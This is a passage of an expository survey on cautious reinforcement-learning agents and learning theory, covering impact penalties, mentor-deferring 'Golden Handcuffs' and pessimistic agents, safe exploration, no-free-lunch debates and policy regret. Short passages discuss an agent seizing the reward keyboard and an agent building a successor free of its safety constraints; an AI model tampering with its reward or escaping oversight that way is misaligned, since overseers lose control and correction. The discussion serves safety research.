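The guarantee also assumes that abstaining is worth 0 for every input, which is false in many environments. *Challenges for Using Impact Regularizers to Avoid Negative Side Effects* (2021) contrasts a cleaning robot, which can usually stop safely, with a car on a highway, which will probably crash if it does nothing. *Low impact agency* (2023) makes the same point with a car about to enter a curve. Both discuss agents that receive penalties for changing the world more than inaction would. *SafeLife 1.0* (2019), which tests agents for side effects, warns that one common version of this penalty may favour inaction when safety requires the agent to act.

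Inaction that is harmless in one agent can also cause harm when many agents do it at once. In December 2025, a power cut darkened traffic signals across San Francisco. According to Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025), its driverless cars treat dark signals as four-way stops but occasionally ask for confirmation first. They crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that Saturday, but so many cars asked at once that a backlog formed, and the delays added to the congestion. Axios' *Power outage shows the robotaxi risk in emergencies* (2025) reported that stalled cars blocked traffic, and warned that hundreds of robotaxis could freeze in an earthquake, flood or fire.

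A car that pauses at one unfamiliar junction causes little disruption. A blackout makes thousands of junctions unfamiliar at once, so pausing becomes more disruptive just when every car is likely to pause. The blackout also violates Liaw and Plaut's assumption that inputs are independent.

A better zero point might be the value of the world without the agent. *A Definition of Catastrophic Performance* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2026) calls this the baseline value and counts any performance below it as detrimental. By this measure, a car stalled in a junction does harm, because the junction would be clear if nobody had deployed the car. To distinguish minor harm from catastrophe, the paper adds a second reference point, the orthogonal value, which is the value of a very simple course of events unrelated to human preferences, such as the world jumping at random between possible states.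 If the baseline is 100 and the orthogonal value is 0, an agent that achieves 99 has done slight harm, while one that achieves 10 has undone most of what made the world good.

### The Golden Handcuffs agent

An agent can yield to a mentor instead of stopping. Ebtekar and Cohen's *Golden Handcuffs make safer AI agents* (2026) combines this with a universal prior like AIXI's. True rewards lie between 0 and 1, but the agent's prior also allows a reward of $-L$, where $L$ is a large number the designers choose. After a long run of good rewards, the agent sees little to gain from trying anything new, and a risk of receiving $-L$.

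If the agent believes that there is a probability $p$ of receiving $-L$ from now on, the value it expects is at most

$$1-(L+1)p$$

With $L=999$, a probability of 0.2% is enough to bring this down to $-1$. A mentor chooses the next action whenever the best value the agent can expect is $-1$ or less. There may be several mentors, human or machine. One of them also takes over at random times, for periods that become rarer and longer, so the agent can learn from what mentors do.

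The agent measures a moment's novelty by its stopping complexity, which is the length of the shortest program that reads the agent's history from the beginning and halts at exactly that moment. The lower the stopping complexity, the more novel the moment. The first time a battery falls below 5% has a low stopping complexity, because a short program can detect it. The 48,213,907th uneventful step has a higher one, because a program can single it out only by counting. The agent's first steps are all novel, because even a program that counts to them is short.

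The safety proof uses the trick behind the dogmatic prior to make the agent cautious. For any environment that fits the history and any program that halts at the present moment, the universal prior also contains a twin environment that behaves the same way until the program halts, then gives a reward of $-L$ forever. The history fits both environments equally well. Each extra bit in the program halves the twin's weight relative to the original, so if a short program can pick out the present moment, the agent assigns a substantial probability to receiving $-L$ forever, and it yields.

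Now let $E$ be any event that a program can recognize in the history, including the agent's latest action, and let $K(E)$ be the length of the shortest program that does so. Ebtekar and Cohen prove that, for some constant $C$, if

$$L\ \ge\ 2^{K(E)+C}$$

then the agent's own policy never causes $E$ before a mentor has. Nobody has to write the program or even think of $E$. The proof also does not require the mentors to recognize the danger, but only to avoid causing it themselves.

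### What the handcuffs cost

The mentors have to work for a very long time. At step $t$, if no mentor period is under way, one begins with probability $\eta=t^{-1/3}$ and lasts for $H=\ln t/(6(1-\gamma))$ steps, where $\gamma$ is the discount factor. On average, $(1-\eta)/\eta$ steps pass between periods, so the mentors' share of the steps is

$$\frac{\eta H}{\eta H+1-\eta}$$

With a discount factor of 0.99, this gives:

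| Around step | Chance that a period begins | Length of a period | Mentors' share |
|---|---|---|---|
| $10^6$ | 1% | 230 steps | 70% |
| $10^9$ | 0.1% | 345 steps | 26% |
| $10^{12}$ | 0.01% | 461 steps | 4% |

At one step per second, the billionth step comes after 32 years. The schedule is therefore more realistic for a mentor that is itself a trusted program than for a person. These figures leave out the steps on which the agent yields because it expects a low value. The expected number of those steps over its whole life is at most

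$$\frac{L}{1-\gamma}\ln\frac{1}{w_\mu}$$

where $w_\mu$ is the prior weight of the true environment. With $L=999$, the same discount factor and a weight of one in a million, that is about 1.4 million steps.

In return, the agent learns to do about as well as its best mentor. At each step, compare its value with that of the best mentor taking over from the same position, and square any shortfall. Over $T$ steps, counting only mentors whom the agent picks with probability at least $\varepsilon$, the expected sum of these squares is at most

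$$\frac{T^{2/3}\ln T}{4(1-\gamma)}+\Big[\frac{4(L+2)^2}{\varepsilon^2}\ln\frac1{w_\mu}+6(L+1)^2\Big]T^{2/3}$$

plus terms that grow no faster than $T^{1/3}$. The average therefore goes to zero, but the factors of $L^2$ conflict with the safety theorem, which needs a large $L$. No shortfall can exceed 1, so the sum can never exceed $T$. The term $6(L+1)^2T^{2/3}$ alone is larger than that until $T$ passes $216(L+1)^6$, which is 216 million steps for $L=9$. If $K(E)+C$ is only 20 bits, $L$ must be about a million, and the bound guarantees nothing for the first $3\times10^{38}$ steps.

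These figures come from the proof, and an actual agent might learn much sooner. But by these figures, no single value of $L$ gives both a broad safety guarantee and a useful performance guarantee. The agent is also uncomputable because it uses the full universal prior.

### The worst case among likely worlds

*Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism* (Cohen and Hutter, 2020) describes an earlier agent that keeps the ordinary range of rewards and gets its caution from a different rule. The agent considers possible environments from most to least probable, by its own estimate, until they cover a fraction $\beta$ of its total belief, such as 95%. It then picks the policy with the best worst-case value among those environments. A larger $\beta$ brings in less likely environments, which makes the agent more pessimistic.

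The agent decides whether to ask its mentor for help by drawing one environment and one model of the mentor at random from its beliefs. It asks for help when the mentor's value in that draw exceeds the agent's own worst-case value by more than a random margin, or when that worst-case value is 0. Cohen and Hutter prove that in the long run the agent does at least as well as the mentor, and that the probability of asking goes to zero. They don't give a rate for either result.

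Their safety theorem uses a twin environment that pays 0 forever once $E$ has happened. If $w_\mu$ is the prior weight of the true environment and $c_E$ is the twin's weight relative to it, the probability that the agent is ever the first to cause $E$ is at most

$$\frac{1-\beta}{c_E\,w_\mu}$$

For example, if the true environment has a weight of one in a million and the twin a thousandth of that, $\beta$ must be within $10^{-11}$ of 1 to keep the risk at 1%. If a period of mentor control first raises the weight of the true environment to 1/2, $\beta$ only needs to be within $5\times10^{-6}$ of 1. The Golden Handcuffs agent does not need this period of mentor control, because its safety condition does not depend on the weight of the true environment.

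Both agents handle only events that their prior can represent. Cohen and Hutter let designers restrict the prior to environments that a computer can simulate within given limits of time and memory. The theorem then covers events that a program can detect within similar limits. The restriction makes the agent computable in principle, though still far too slow to build.

Cohen and Hutter also argue, informally, that pessimism makes an agent less likely to tamper with its reward. Suppose operators type in the rewards at a keyboard. The agent cannot tell whether its reward depends on the operators' satisfaction or on whatever number is typed. An ordinary Bayesian agent might seize the keyboard to find out. A pessimistic agent that takes both possibilities seriously assumes the worse one, in which seizing the keyboard earns low reward because the operators are not satisfied. Cohen and Hutter do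 not consider the matter settled.

### Falling back on a conservative policy

The agents of the last two sections are far from practical, but a narrower form of caution already works on real machines. *Safe Exploration via Policy Priors* (Wendl, As and colleagues, 2026) starts from a safe but mediocre policy, obtained from a simulator or recorded data. It assigns a cost to harmful behaviour and sets a budget $d$ for the expected cost of each episode.

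Before each action, the SOOPER algorithm adds the cost so far to a pessimistic estimate of the cost of taking the action and then switching to the safe policy. If the total is below the budget $d$, the agent takes the action, and otherwise the safe policy takes over. With a budget of 25 and a cost so far of 15, the agent takes the action if the estimate is 8 but not if it is 12. Between episodes, the agent practises in a learned model of the environment, where a run ends as soon as the safe policy would take over. This encourages the agent to find better routes that never need the safe policy. During practice, it also earns a bonus for visiting situations where the model is uncertain.

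Wendl and colleagues prove that, with high probability, the agent stays within its budget in every episode while its regret over $N$ episodes is of the order of $\Gamma^{7/2}\sqrt N$. The benchmark is the best policy that respects the budget. $\Gamma$ measures how much there is to learn about the environment's dynamics, and regret is sublinear only if $\Gamma$ grows more slowly than $N^{1/7}$. The proof assumes that:

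- the dynamics, rewards and costs change smoothly, at rates with known limits, and the noise follows a bell curve;
- the agent's error bars contain the true dynamics;
- the safe policy respects the budget in every environment the agent considers possible at the start, and from any state its expected future cost is no higher than the optimal policy's;
- someone resets the system after each episode.

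The third assumption replaces Liaw and Plaut's harmless "abstain" and suits a moving car much better. It is still demanding, because the safe policy must handle any state the learner has steered into.

In simulated tasks whose dynamics differed from those the safe policy was trained on, SOOPER always stayed within its budget. It did at least as well as any rival method that also stayed within budget. Wendl and colleagues then trained a small remote-controlled race car directly on the track, where it had to reach a goal behind three tyres while avoiding them. Over five repetitions, the car ended with about twice the reward of its starting policy and respected the constraint throughout.

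These results are encouraging, but the experiments estimate uncertainty from the disagreement between several neural networks, and the resulting error bars are not guaranteed to contain the true values. A limit on expected cost also permits rare disasters. If a crash has a cost of 10 and the limit is 0.1 per episode, a policy that crashes in 1% of episodes is acceptable. Wendl and colleagues list stricter constraints on particular states and learning without resets as open problems.

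### Harms that are familiar or hard to describe

Caution about novelty protects against the first occurrence of a harm, but it gives the agent no reason to avoid harm that the mentors already cause routinely, such as a factory's daily pollution. The Golden Handcuffs theorem extends the protection somewhat beyond the first occurrence. If $L$ is 1,000 times the required minimum, the agent's own policy cannot be responsible for any of the first 36 occurrences of $E$, so a single accident by a mentor does not end the protection.

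Harms without a short description are a harder problem. For example, no short program detects that a person has come to harm. If a designer defines $E$ as the set of all actions that would lead to a death, a program for $E$ has to predict the consequences of actions, so it may be nearly as long as a program for the whole environment. Each extra bit of program length doubles the $L$ that safety requires and makes the number of steps before the performance bound guarantees anything about 64 times larger.

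A partial answer is that causing a complicated harm often requires a simple new step. An agent may have no concise concept of a poisoned river, but if it can poison the river only by opening a valve that nobody has opened before, it will defer to a mentor before opening it. This protection fails when the harm results entirely from familiar actions.

An agent that yields to its mentor at the last moment may also yield too late. In an example from Cohen and Hutter, a mentor chooses between heads and tails by tossing a fair coin, although heads earns 1 and tails only 1/2. The pessimistic agent learns to choose heads more often than tails. Let $E$ be the event that an observer becomes 99% sure that the choices are biased. If the mentor acted alone, $E$ would probably never happen, but with the agent it happens with probability 1. A sufficiently pessimistic agent is very unlikely to cause $E$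 itself, so almost always the agent's earlier choices bring $E$ close and the mentor's fair toss completes it. The theorem would still count the agent as safe if $E$ were the collapse of a bridge. Ebtekar and Cohen acknowledge the underlying problem that each mentor inherits the results of what others have done.

They also point out that an agent in golden handcuffs might build a successor without them, which a mentor may be unable to stop. The agent also cannot tell good novelty from bad. Achieving something no mentor can is itself a new event, often with a short description, so a large enough $L$ rules it out along with the disasters. More capable or adventurous mentors would relax this limit, if someone can first establish that they are safe.

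## Whether an average over all worlds is a neutral standard

Each of the guarantees so far gives a designer a reason to prefer some learners to others. Wolpert's theorems seem to remove these reasons, because they show that all learners have the same average success over all possible worlds. The conflict is sharpest for meta-induction, whose guarantee holds in every world.

Schurz and Thorn (2017), in *A Priori Advantages of Meta-Induction and the No Free Lunch Theorem*, prove that in the long run meta-induction dominates every fixed rule that predicts from past events alone. Meta-induction never does worse than such a rule if it has access to the rule, and in some worlds it does better. For example, an adversary that always works against the rule can keep the rule's success rate at 1/2 or below. If the meta-inductivist also has access to a method that happens to predict the resulting sequence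 perfectly, the meta-inductivist's success rate approaches 1.

A method that never does worse and sometimes does better ought to have a higher average. By Wolpert's calculation, it doesn't.

### Equal weight on every sequence

Schurz accepts Wolpert's mathematics, and in *The No Free Lunch Theorem* (2019) he uses it against another defender of induction, the philosopher Roger White, who had argued that sequences friendly to induction far outnumber unfriendly ones. If a rule must answer 0 or 1 in each round, each possible record of its hits and misses fits exactly one sequence of events, because the event matches the rule's answer on a hit and is the opposite on a miss. Over 20 rounds, every such rule therefore gets exactly 15 answers right on 15,504 of the 1,048,576 possible sequences, whether it follows past patterns or bets against them.

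Schurz disputes the weighting. A state-uniform prior gives every sequence of events the same weight. Any history then has two equally weighted continuations, so after a thousand 1s in a row the probability of another 1 is still 1/2. No amount of evidence can change this, and Schurz calls the prior hostile to induction.

A frequency-uniform prior instead gives equal weight to every long-run frequency of 1s. After $k$ 1s in $n$ events, the probability that the next event is a 1 is

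$$\frac{k+1}{n+2}$$

which is 1,001/1,002 after a thousand 1s. This prior favours regular sequences. Among sequences of three events, it gives 111 a weight of 1/4 and 101 a weight of only 1/12, where the state-uniform prior gives both 1/8.

### Is the average a belief?

Wolpert answers that the theorems add up results over all targets in order to compare learners, which doesn't require believing, as Schurz supposes, that all targets are equally probable. He adds that the objection that the real world isn't uniform doesn't help anyone choose a learner unless the critic says which non-uniform distribution is right. Wolpert also offers a version that averages over priors instead of targets. If learner A beats learner B under some priors, it loses by a corresponding amount under the rest.

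Schurz (2023), in *Meta-induction as a solution to the no free lunch theorem*, replies that an unweighted sum is a uniform prior in all but name. Dividing the sum by the number of targets gives the average, which is the expected result under equal probabilities. An average over priors, he says, is the same thing one level up. His example is an event that has an unknown probability $p$ of being 1. If all values of $p$ count equally, the expected probability is

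$$\int_0^1 p\,dp=\frac12$$

His conclusion is right, but this example doesn't establish it, because it covers only one event. Let the same $p$ govern two independent events. The expected probability of getting 1 twice is then

$$\int_0^1 p^2\,dp=\frac13$$

The sequence 00 also gets 1/3, and 01 and 10 get 1/6 each. This is the frequency-uniform prior, under which learning works very well. Wolpert's average covers every possible prior over whole sequences, which for two events means every set of four non-negative numbers that add up to 1. That collection is symmetric across the four sequences, so the average prior gives each of them 1/4, which is again the state-uniform prior. Averaging over priors can therefore favour learning or rule it out, depending on which priors go into the average.

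Thorn and Psillos (2023), in *Introduction to the Special Issue*, describe the open question as whether any no-free-lunch result holds without weights that exclude worlds friendly to induction. For weighted averages in repeated yes-or-no prediction, none does. If the next event after some possible history is 1 with probability 0.6, a method that predicts 1 there has a higher expected success than one that predicts 0 there and is otherwise identical. All methods can therefore tie only if the probability is 1/2 after every history, and only the state-uniform prior has this property. Under that prior, past events give no information about the next one, so no method can learn from them.

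Wolpert is right that nobody needs to believe in the uniform prior to prove his theorem. But the tie in average performance is a reason to be indifferent between learners only for someone who would weight all worlds equally.

### A prior that Schurz does not hold

Wolpert also takes Schurz to be recommending the frequency-uniform prior, and objects that physics contradicts it. Statistical physics gives equal weight to each pattern. If 100 atomic spins can each point up or down, the probability that between 40 and 60 of them point up is about 96% with equal weight on patterns, but about 21% with equal weight on frequencies. Wolpert says that thousands of experiments support equal weight on patterns.

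This misattributes the prior. Schurz replies that it belongs to inductivists in the tradition of Pierre-Simon Laplace and that he has never preferred it. His 2017 work with Thorn supports this. They wrote that there is no objective answer to which prior is more natural, and that the optimality of meta-induction doesn't depend on one.

The evidence from physics couldn't settle the question anyway, because inferring a prior from past experiments is itself induction. Schurz and Thorn object to this inference when learning theorists use it to defend induction. Someone who gave every sequence equal weight could learn nothing from those thousands of experiments.

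### Why both theorems are true

Under the state-uniform prior, an infinite sequence of events is distributed like tosses of a fair coin. With probability 1, every method that can't see the future has a long-run success rate of 1/2, and so does a meta-inductivist who draws on such methods. There are uncountably many worlds in which meta-induction has a higher long-run success rate than a rival, but their total probability is zero.

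For example, suppose every event happens twice in a row, as in 1, 1, 0, 0, 0, 0, 1, 1. A method that predicts 0.5 in odd rounds and repeats the last event in even rounds has a success rate of 3/4 in all such worlds, and a meta-inductivist with access to it approaches at least the same rate. There are uncountably many of these worlds, one for each infinite sequence of matching pairs. But the probability that the first ten pairs all match is 1/1,024, and the probability that every pair matches is zero. Since these worlds together have zero probability, an advantage of 1/4 in them adds nothing to an average, so meta-induction can dominate a rival and still have the same expected success.

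Under the frequency-uniform prior, the probabilities are reversed. Majority induction, which predicts whichever event has been more common so far, has a long-run success rate equal to the larger of $p$ and $1-p$. This rate averages 3/4 and is above 1/2 unless $p$ is exactly 1/2, which has probability zero.

Schurz concludes that a reasonable prior should give some positive probability to the worlds where meta-induction wins. His better reason is that an intelligent method can achieve something only in those worlds. In worlds where events are like tosses of a fair coin, all methods do equally well in the long run, so such worlds have no bearing on the choice between methods. The fact that the worlds where meta-induction wins are uncountable is a weak reason, because the worlds where no method beats chance are uncountable too.

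That argument doesn't apply to finite runs, where meta-induction can fall slightly behind and every sequence has a positive probability. But regular worlds quickly become rare as runs get longer. Any rule that predicts 0 or 1 for each event gets at least 75% right on 2.1% of all sequences of 20 events, and on only about three in ten million sequences of 100.

### Comparing two learners world by world

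Wolpert reconciles the theorems in another way, which also works for finite runs. His theorems compare the errors of each learner taken alone. They don't restrict how the errors of two learners line up in the same world. Suppose there are three worlds, with these error rates:

| | World 1 | World 2 | World 3 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Learner A | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.3 | 0.2 |
| Learner B | 0.2 | 0.3 | 0.1 | 0.2 |

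Both learners have the same three error rates, as the strongest form of the theorem requires. But A beats B by 0.1 in two of the three worlds, and B beats A by 0.2 in the third. Wolpert calls such asymmetries head-to-head distinctions and counts them as free lunches. Meta-induction's guarantee is one of them, because it limits how far the meta-inductivist can fall behind its rivals in any single world, while the rivals have no such limit.

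Wolpert suggests that head-to-head distinctions may have mattered in evolution, where organisms compete with one another. As with ERM and risk maximization, though, he doesn't count them as a reason to prefer a learner. Schurz says that the idea comes close to his own account of the short run. The two mostly agree on the mathematics here but disagree about whether anyone should care about the comparison. Someone who does care still has to choose between A, which wins more often in the table, and B, which has the smaller worst shortfall there.

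### The opposite of meta-induction

In his other argument, Wolpert again compares cross-validation with anti-cross-validation, using each to choose between the majority and anti-majority learners. Ignoring ties, one procedure is right exactly when the other is wrong, so their expected error rates add up to 1. Cross-validation therefore does worse than a coin toss under any prior that makes anti-cross-validation do better than a coin toss, and such priors exist by the no-free-lunch theorem. Wolpert concludes that no method is guaranteed to succeed in every case where some method does.

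Schurz grants the example but calls it a tournament, in which the competing meta-methods can't see each other's predictions. His theorem is about games in which the meta-inductivist can see what the other methods predict. With that access, its success converges to the anti-inductive method's success in worlds where that method is best. Convergence takes time. For example, if the anti-inductive method is wrong in the first ten rounds and right from then on, it has as many correct predictions as its opposite only after twenty rounds.

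The reply is correct, but Wolpert can repeat the construction with a method that waits for each of the enlarged meta-inductivist's predictions and then predicts the opposite. That method can't join the pool, because each of the two would need the other's prediction before making its own. Every forecaster therefore has at least one rival that it can't copy, so Wolpert's conclusion still holds, though it doesn't affect the guarantee relative to accessible methods.

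### All sequences of 20 events

Schurz and Thorn tested these results by running several methods on every yes-or-no sequence of 20 events. Majority induction predicts the more frequent outcome so far, or 0.5 in a tie. Majority anti-induction predicts the opposite of majority induction, and averaging always predicts 0.5. Two meta-inductive methods base their predictions on these three. Imitate the best copies the method with the best record so far, and regret weighting weights each method by how far it is ahead of regret weighting itself. Scores are based on absolute error, with a maximum total of 20.

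| Method | Sequences with a score below 8 | Sequences with a score above 12 | Average, state-uniform | Average, frequency-uniform |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Majority induction | 13.7% | 14.9% | 10 | 13.30 |
| Majority anti-induction | 14.9% | 13.7% | 10 | 6.70 |
| Averaging | 0% | 0% | 10 | 10 |
| Imitate the best | 13.2% | 13.9% | 10 | 12.74 |
| Regret weighting | 0% | 13.3% | 10 | 12.73 |

The state-uniform averages are all equal, as the theorem requires, but the spreads are very different. Regret weighting gets nearly as many high scores as majority induction and never scores below 8. Its theoretical bound is much weaker, guaranteeing only that it scores no more than 7.7 points below the best of the three basic methods. This protection comes with many slightly poor results. Regret weighting scores below 10 on 60% of sequences, compared with 48% for majority induction.

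The frequency-uniform column gives equal weight to ten bands of frequencies. (With equal weight on each of the 21 possible frequencies, majority induction would average about 14.2.) Majority induction has the highest average in this column, even though it is the worst of the five when 40% to 60% of the events are 1s. In that range it averages 8.83, while its opposite averages 11.17. About 74% of all sequences fall in that range, which is why majority induction has no advantage when every sequence counts equally.

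Later simulations, which Schurz cites in his reply, add exponential weighting as a sixth method. It also averages exactly 10. They show as well that the ranking depends on how the score treats large errors. With squared error, averaging loses 0.25 per round and always totals 15. Majority induction and its opposite both average about 10.9 under the state-uniform prior, because a confident wrong answer now costs four times as much as an answer of 0.5. Each combination of prior and scoring rule gives a different result:

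| | Absolute error | Squared error |
|---|---|---|
| **State-uniform prior** | All six methods tie | Averaging is best |
| **Frequency-uniform prior** | Majority induction is best | Exponential weighting is best |

### Choosing a standard

Schurz defends meta-induction in the short run on the grounds that it achieves high success in regular worlds and protects against heavy losses in irregular ones, with only a small regret. He says that these advantages hold even under the state-uniform prior, which is true as a description of the spread of scores. But someone who actually held that prior would have no reason to learn, because the next event is always a fair coin toss under it. Their best prediction would be the same after every history, whatever the scoring rule, and with squared error it would always be 0.5.

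A designer therefore has to justify learning in some other way. One option is to give extra weight to regular worlds, in which case Wolpert's demand is fair and the designer should say which worlds and how much weight. The other is to stop averaging and consider how far the learner might fall behind in any one world. Schurz's bound limits this shortfall without a prior, and no theorem of Wolpert's undermines it, but judging a learner by its regret instead of its average performance is still a choice.

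## Whether an agent is judged from where it stands or from where it could have been

Schurz's bound adds up a learner's shortfall along the history that the learner itself produced. This causes no problem in weather forecasting, because the forecast doesn't affect the weather. But when an agent's early actions determine which rewards are available later, the sum can leave out most of the reward the agent lost.

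### Two kinds of regret

Arora, Dekel and Tewari (2012), in *Online Bandit Learning against an Adaptive Adversary*, study a player who takes an action $X_t$ in each of $T$ rounds. The adversary is adaptive, which means that the reward $r_t(X_1,\dots,X_t)$ can depend on everything the player has done so far. (They write losses instead of rewards, which changes nothing.) The benchmark is the best constant action $y$. Ordinary regret is

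$$\max_y\ \mathbb E\Big[\sum_{t=1}^{T} r_t(X_1,\dots,X_{t-1},y)-r_t(X_1,\dots,X_t)\Big]$$

This replaces only the action in round $t$ and keeps the player's real past. Policy regret replaces the past as well:

$$\max_y\ \sum_{t=1}^{T} r_t(y,\dots,y)-\mathbb E\Big[\sum_{t=1}^{T} r_t(X_1,\dots,X_t)\Big]$$

Ordinary regret and policy regret are equal if each reward depends only on the latest action, but they are very different in the Heaven or Hell problem. Suppose the agent takes $\alpha$ in the world where $\alpha$ leads to hell. In the first round, $\beta$ would have earned 1 more. In every later round the agent is in hell, where both actions earn 0, so its ordinary regret is 1 however long the run. An agent that had played $\beta$ from the start would have earned $T$ over $T$ rounds, so the policy regret is $T$.

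Arora and colleagues object that ordinary regret assumes an impossible situation, in which the adversary reacts to the player's real actions while the player secretly plays others. A player can also keep ordinary regret low by making the alternatives worse. For example, if the adversary responds to a certain action by making every action earn nothing in the next round, a player who repeats that action forever has almost no ordinary regret.

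The repeated prisoner's dilemma shows the difference without any permanent trap. Let each player earn 0.6 if both cooperate and 0.2 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector earns 1 and the other earns 0. The partner plays tit-for-tat, cooperating at first and then copying the agent's previous move. Over 1,000 rounds:

| Agent | Total reward | Ordinary regret | Policy regret |
|---|---|---|---|
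| Always defects | 200.8 | 0 | 399.2 |
| Always cooperates | 600 | 400 | 0 |

The defector has no ordinary regret because, from the second round on, its partner is defecting and cooperation would earn 0. The cooperator has a lot, because it could have earned 0.4 more in any single round by defecting. *Policy Regret in Repeated Games* (2018) examines whether an agent with no policy regret must also have no ordinary regret. The cooperator is a counterexample, at least when the benchmark is a constant action. An agent designed to minimize ordinary regret would learn to defect here and earn a third of what the cooperator earns.

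### Adversaries that never forget

Arora and colleagues prove that no player can guarantee sublinear policy regret against every adaptive adversary. The adversary looks up the player's most likely first action, which has a probability of at least $1/k$ if there are $k$ actions. If the player takes it, every later reward is 0. Otherwise, every later reward is 1. Any other constant action would have earned the full amount, so the policy regret is at least

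$$\frac{T-1}{k}$$

The ordinary regret is zero, because nothing the player does after the first round affects its reward. With two actions, this is the Heaven or Hell problem again. Having more actions does not help the player, because the adversary can instead make only the player's *least* likely first action safe, which raises the policy regret to at least $(1-1/k)(T-1)$.

Some standard algorithms also fail against adversaries that keep reacting throughout the game. Arora and colleagues consider an adversary that runs its own copy of EXP3, a version of exponential weighting for bandits, and gives each action a loss equal to the copy's current probability of choosing it. EXP3's expected loss is then at least $1/k$ per round with $k$ actions, or 0.1 with ten. A player who repeated one action would drive down the copy's probability of choosing it, and the player's average loss would go to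 zero.

The positive result is for adversaries whose reaction depends on only the last $m$ actions and the current one. Tit-for-tat has $m=1$. The player takes any bandit algorithm with low ordinary regret and slows it down. It repeats each chosen action for a batch of $\tau$ rounds, then reports the average reward to the algorithm as if the batch had been a single round. After the first $m$ rounds of a batch, the adversary remembers only the current action, so the remaining rounds show what that action earns when played constantly. If the original algorithm has ordinary regret of at most $R(J)$ over $J$ rounds, and $\tau>m$, the policy regret is at most

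$$\tau\,R\!\left(\frac T\tau\right)+\frac{Tm}{\tau}+\tau$$

The middle term covers the start of each batch, when earlier actions still affect the rewards. For bandits, the best choice of $\tau$ gives policy regret of order $T^{2/3}$, compared with $\sqrt T$ for ordinary regret.

With EXP3, ten actions and a million rounds, the bound on ordinary regret is about 0.013 per round. Against an adversary that remembers one round, batches of 18 rounds give a bound on policy regret of 0.11 per round. If the adversary remembers ten rounds, the same batches give a bound of 0.61, but a player who knows the memory length $m$ can use batches of 135 and lower the bound to 0.22. The guarantee weakens quickly as the memory grows, although the player can have sublinear regret without knowing $m$. Arora and colleagues compare bounded memory to Ryabko and Hutter's condition that an agent can recover quickly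 from mistakes.

### Expert methods that act

The same problem arises in Schurz's action games, where the methods in the pool recommend actions instead of predictions. The exponential weighting bound still holds, but only for scores that take the agent's past actions as given.

Suppose the pool consists of one method that always cooperates and one that always defects, and the partner plays tit-for-tat. In each round, defecting earns 0.4 or 0.2 more than cooperating, depending on the partner's move. The weight therefore moves to the defecting method, and the agent's average reward falls to 0.2. The theorem holds but does not rule out this fall, because each method's score was computed against a partner whom the agent's own defections had provoked.

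Daniela de Farias and Nimrod Megiddo proposed a remedy in the 2000s. Their agent follows one expert for a long stretch and scores that expert by the average reward it actually earned. It mostly returns to the expert with the best average, occasionally tries the others, and makes the stretches longer over time. In a stretch of 100 rounds, the cooperating expert averages at least 0.594, even if the partner starts by punishing an earlier defection. The defecting expert averages at most 0.208, so the agent learns to cooperate.

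As Arora and colleagues describe it, the analysis assumes that repeating a constant action for long enough reveals its true value *at any point in the game*. This is a strong condition, because long stretches help the agent see the delayed effects of its actions but don't make those effects reversible. For example, a partner might cooperate until the agent's first defection and then defect forever. Once the agent has tried the defecting method, a stretch of cooperation earns 0 instead of 0.6, however long it lasts.

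### Strong and weak asymptotic optimality

A standard can take all the later effects of an action into account and still judge the agent from where it stands. Lattimore and Hutter (2011), in *Asymptotically Optimal Agents*, define two standards of this kind. Let $V^\pi_\mu(h_{<t})$ be the expected discounted reward from step $t$ onwards, given the history so far, and let $V^*_\mu(h_{<t})$ be the highest value that any policy could achieve after that same history. A policy is strongly asymptotically optimal if, in every environment $\mu$ of the class,

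$$V^*_\mu(h_{<t})-V^\pi_\mu(h_{<t})\to 0$$

It is weakly asymptotically optimal if the average of this gap over all steps so far goes to zero. (For random policies or environments, both limits must hold with probability 1.) A weakly optimal agent can keep making serious mistakes forever, as long as the fraction of steps they take up goes to zero. For example, an agent with one good and one bad bandit arm might pull the bad one only at steps 1, 2, 4, 8 and so on, which is 20 times in the first million steps. In this bandit it meets the weak standard but not the strong one, because each bad pull lowers its expected reward at that step.

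Both standards compare policies after a history that the agent itself produced. In hell every policy has value 0, so an agent that went there at the first step meets even the strong standard. Lattimore and Hutter point this out and suspect that the problem is unavoidable for learning in environments with traps.

### Why AIXI does not qualify

Hutter had conjectured that AIXI was weakly asymptotically optimal in all computable environments. Laurent Orseau refuted this in *Optimality Issues of Universal Greedy Agents with Static Priors* and extended the result to any fixed prior. He called the cause the "good enough effect", in which a Bayesian agent at some point decides that its current strategy is good enough and stops exploring.

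*Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* gives a short proof that AIXI can fall short of the optimal value forever. In an environment $\mu$, action $\beta$ earns 1/2, and action $\alpha$ starts a stretch of zero reward that covers nearly all of the agent's planning horizon. Suppose AIXI took $\alpha$ infinitely often. Each time, the true value of its policy would be close to 0, so by on-policy convergence the value it expects at those moments would eventually be close to 0 too. But $\mu$ is deterministic and always fits the history, so its weight never falls below the prior weight $w(\mu)$. Since $\beta$ earns 1/2 in $\mu$, AIXI must always expect at least $w(\mu)/2$, which is a contradiction. AIXI therefore stops taking $\alpha$ at some step. Another computable environment is identical to $\mu$ until that step, but afterwards $\alpha$ leads to a reward of 1 forever. AIXI never takes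 $\alpha$ again to discover this, so it falls short by 1/2 at every step from then on.

An example from Cohen and colleagues shows that it can be sensible to stop exploring. One action always earns 0.5. The other earns 0 until some unknown step and 1 from then on, but with prior probability 1/2 it earns 0 forever. With a discount factor of 0.9, trying the second action once at the beginning raises the expected value from 0.5 to 0.5875. If the agent tries it at step 100 and gets nothing, the probability that it will always earn 0 rises to 102/103. Another try is then worth at most 0.455, so a Bayesian agent never tries it again. If the action starts earning 1 at step 101, the agent misses half of the available reward forever, but it made no mistake given what it knew.

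### Which agents qualify

Lattimore and Hutter prove that no deterministic policy is strongly asymptotically optimal in all computable environments, for any computable discount function. Suppose "up" always earns 1/2 and "down" always earns 0. With a discount factor of 0.99, the next 29 steps carry just over a quarter of the remaining weight, so starting a run of 29 "downs" puts the policy's value well below 1/2. A strongly asymptotically optimal policy can therefore make only finitely many such runs. A second environment is the same until after the last run, but from then on 29 consecutive "downs" unlock a reward of 1 for every further "down". The policy sees the same rewards in both environments, so it acts the same way, never unlocks the higher reward, and falls short of the optimal value by at least 0.24 forever.

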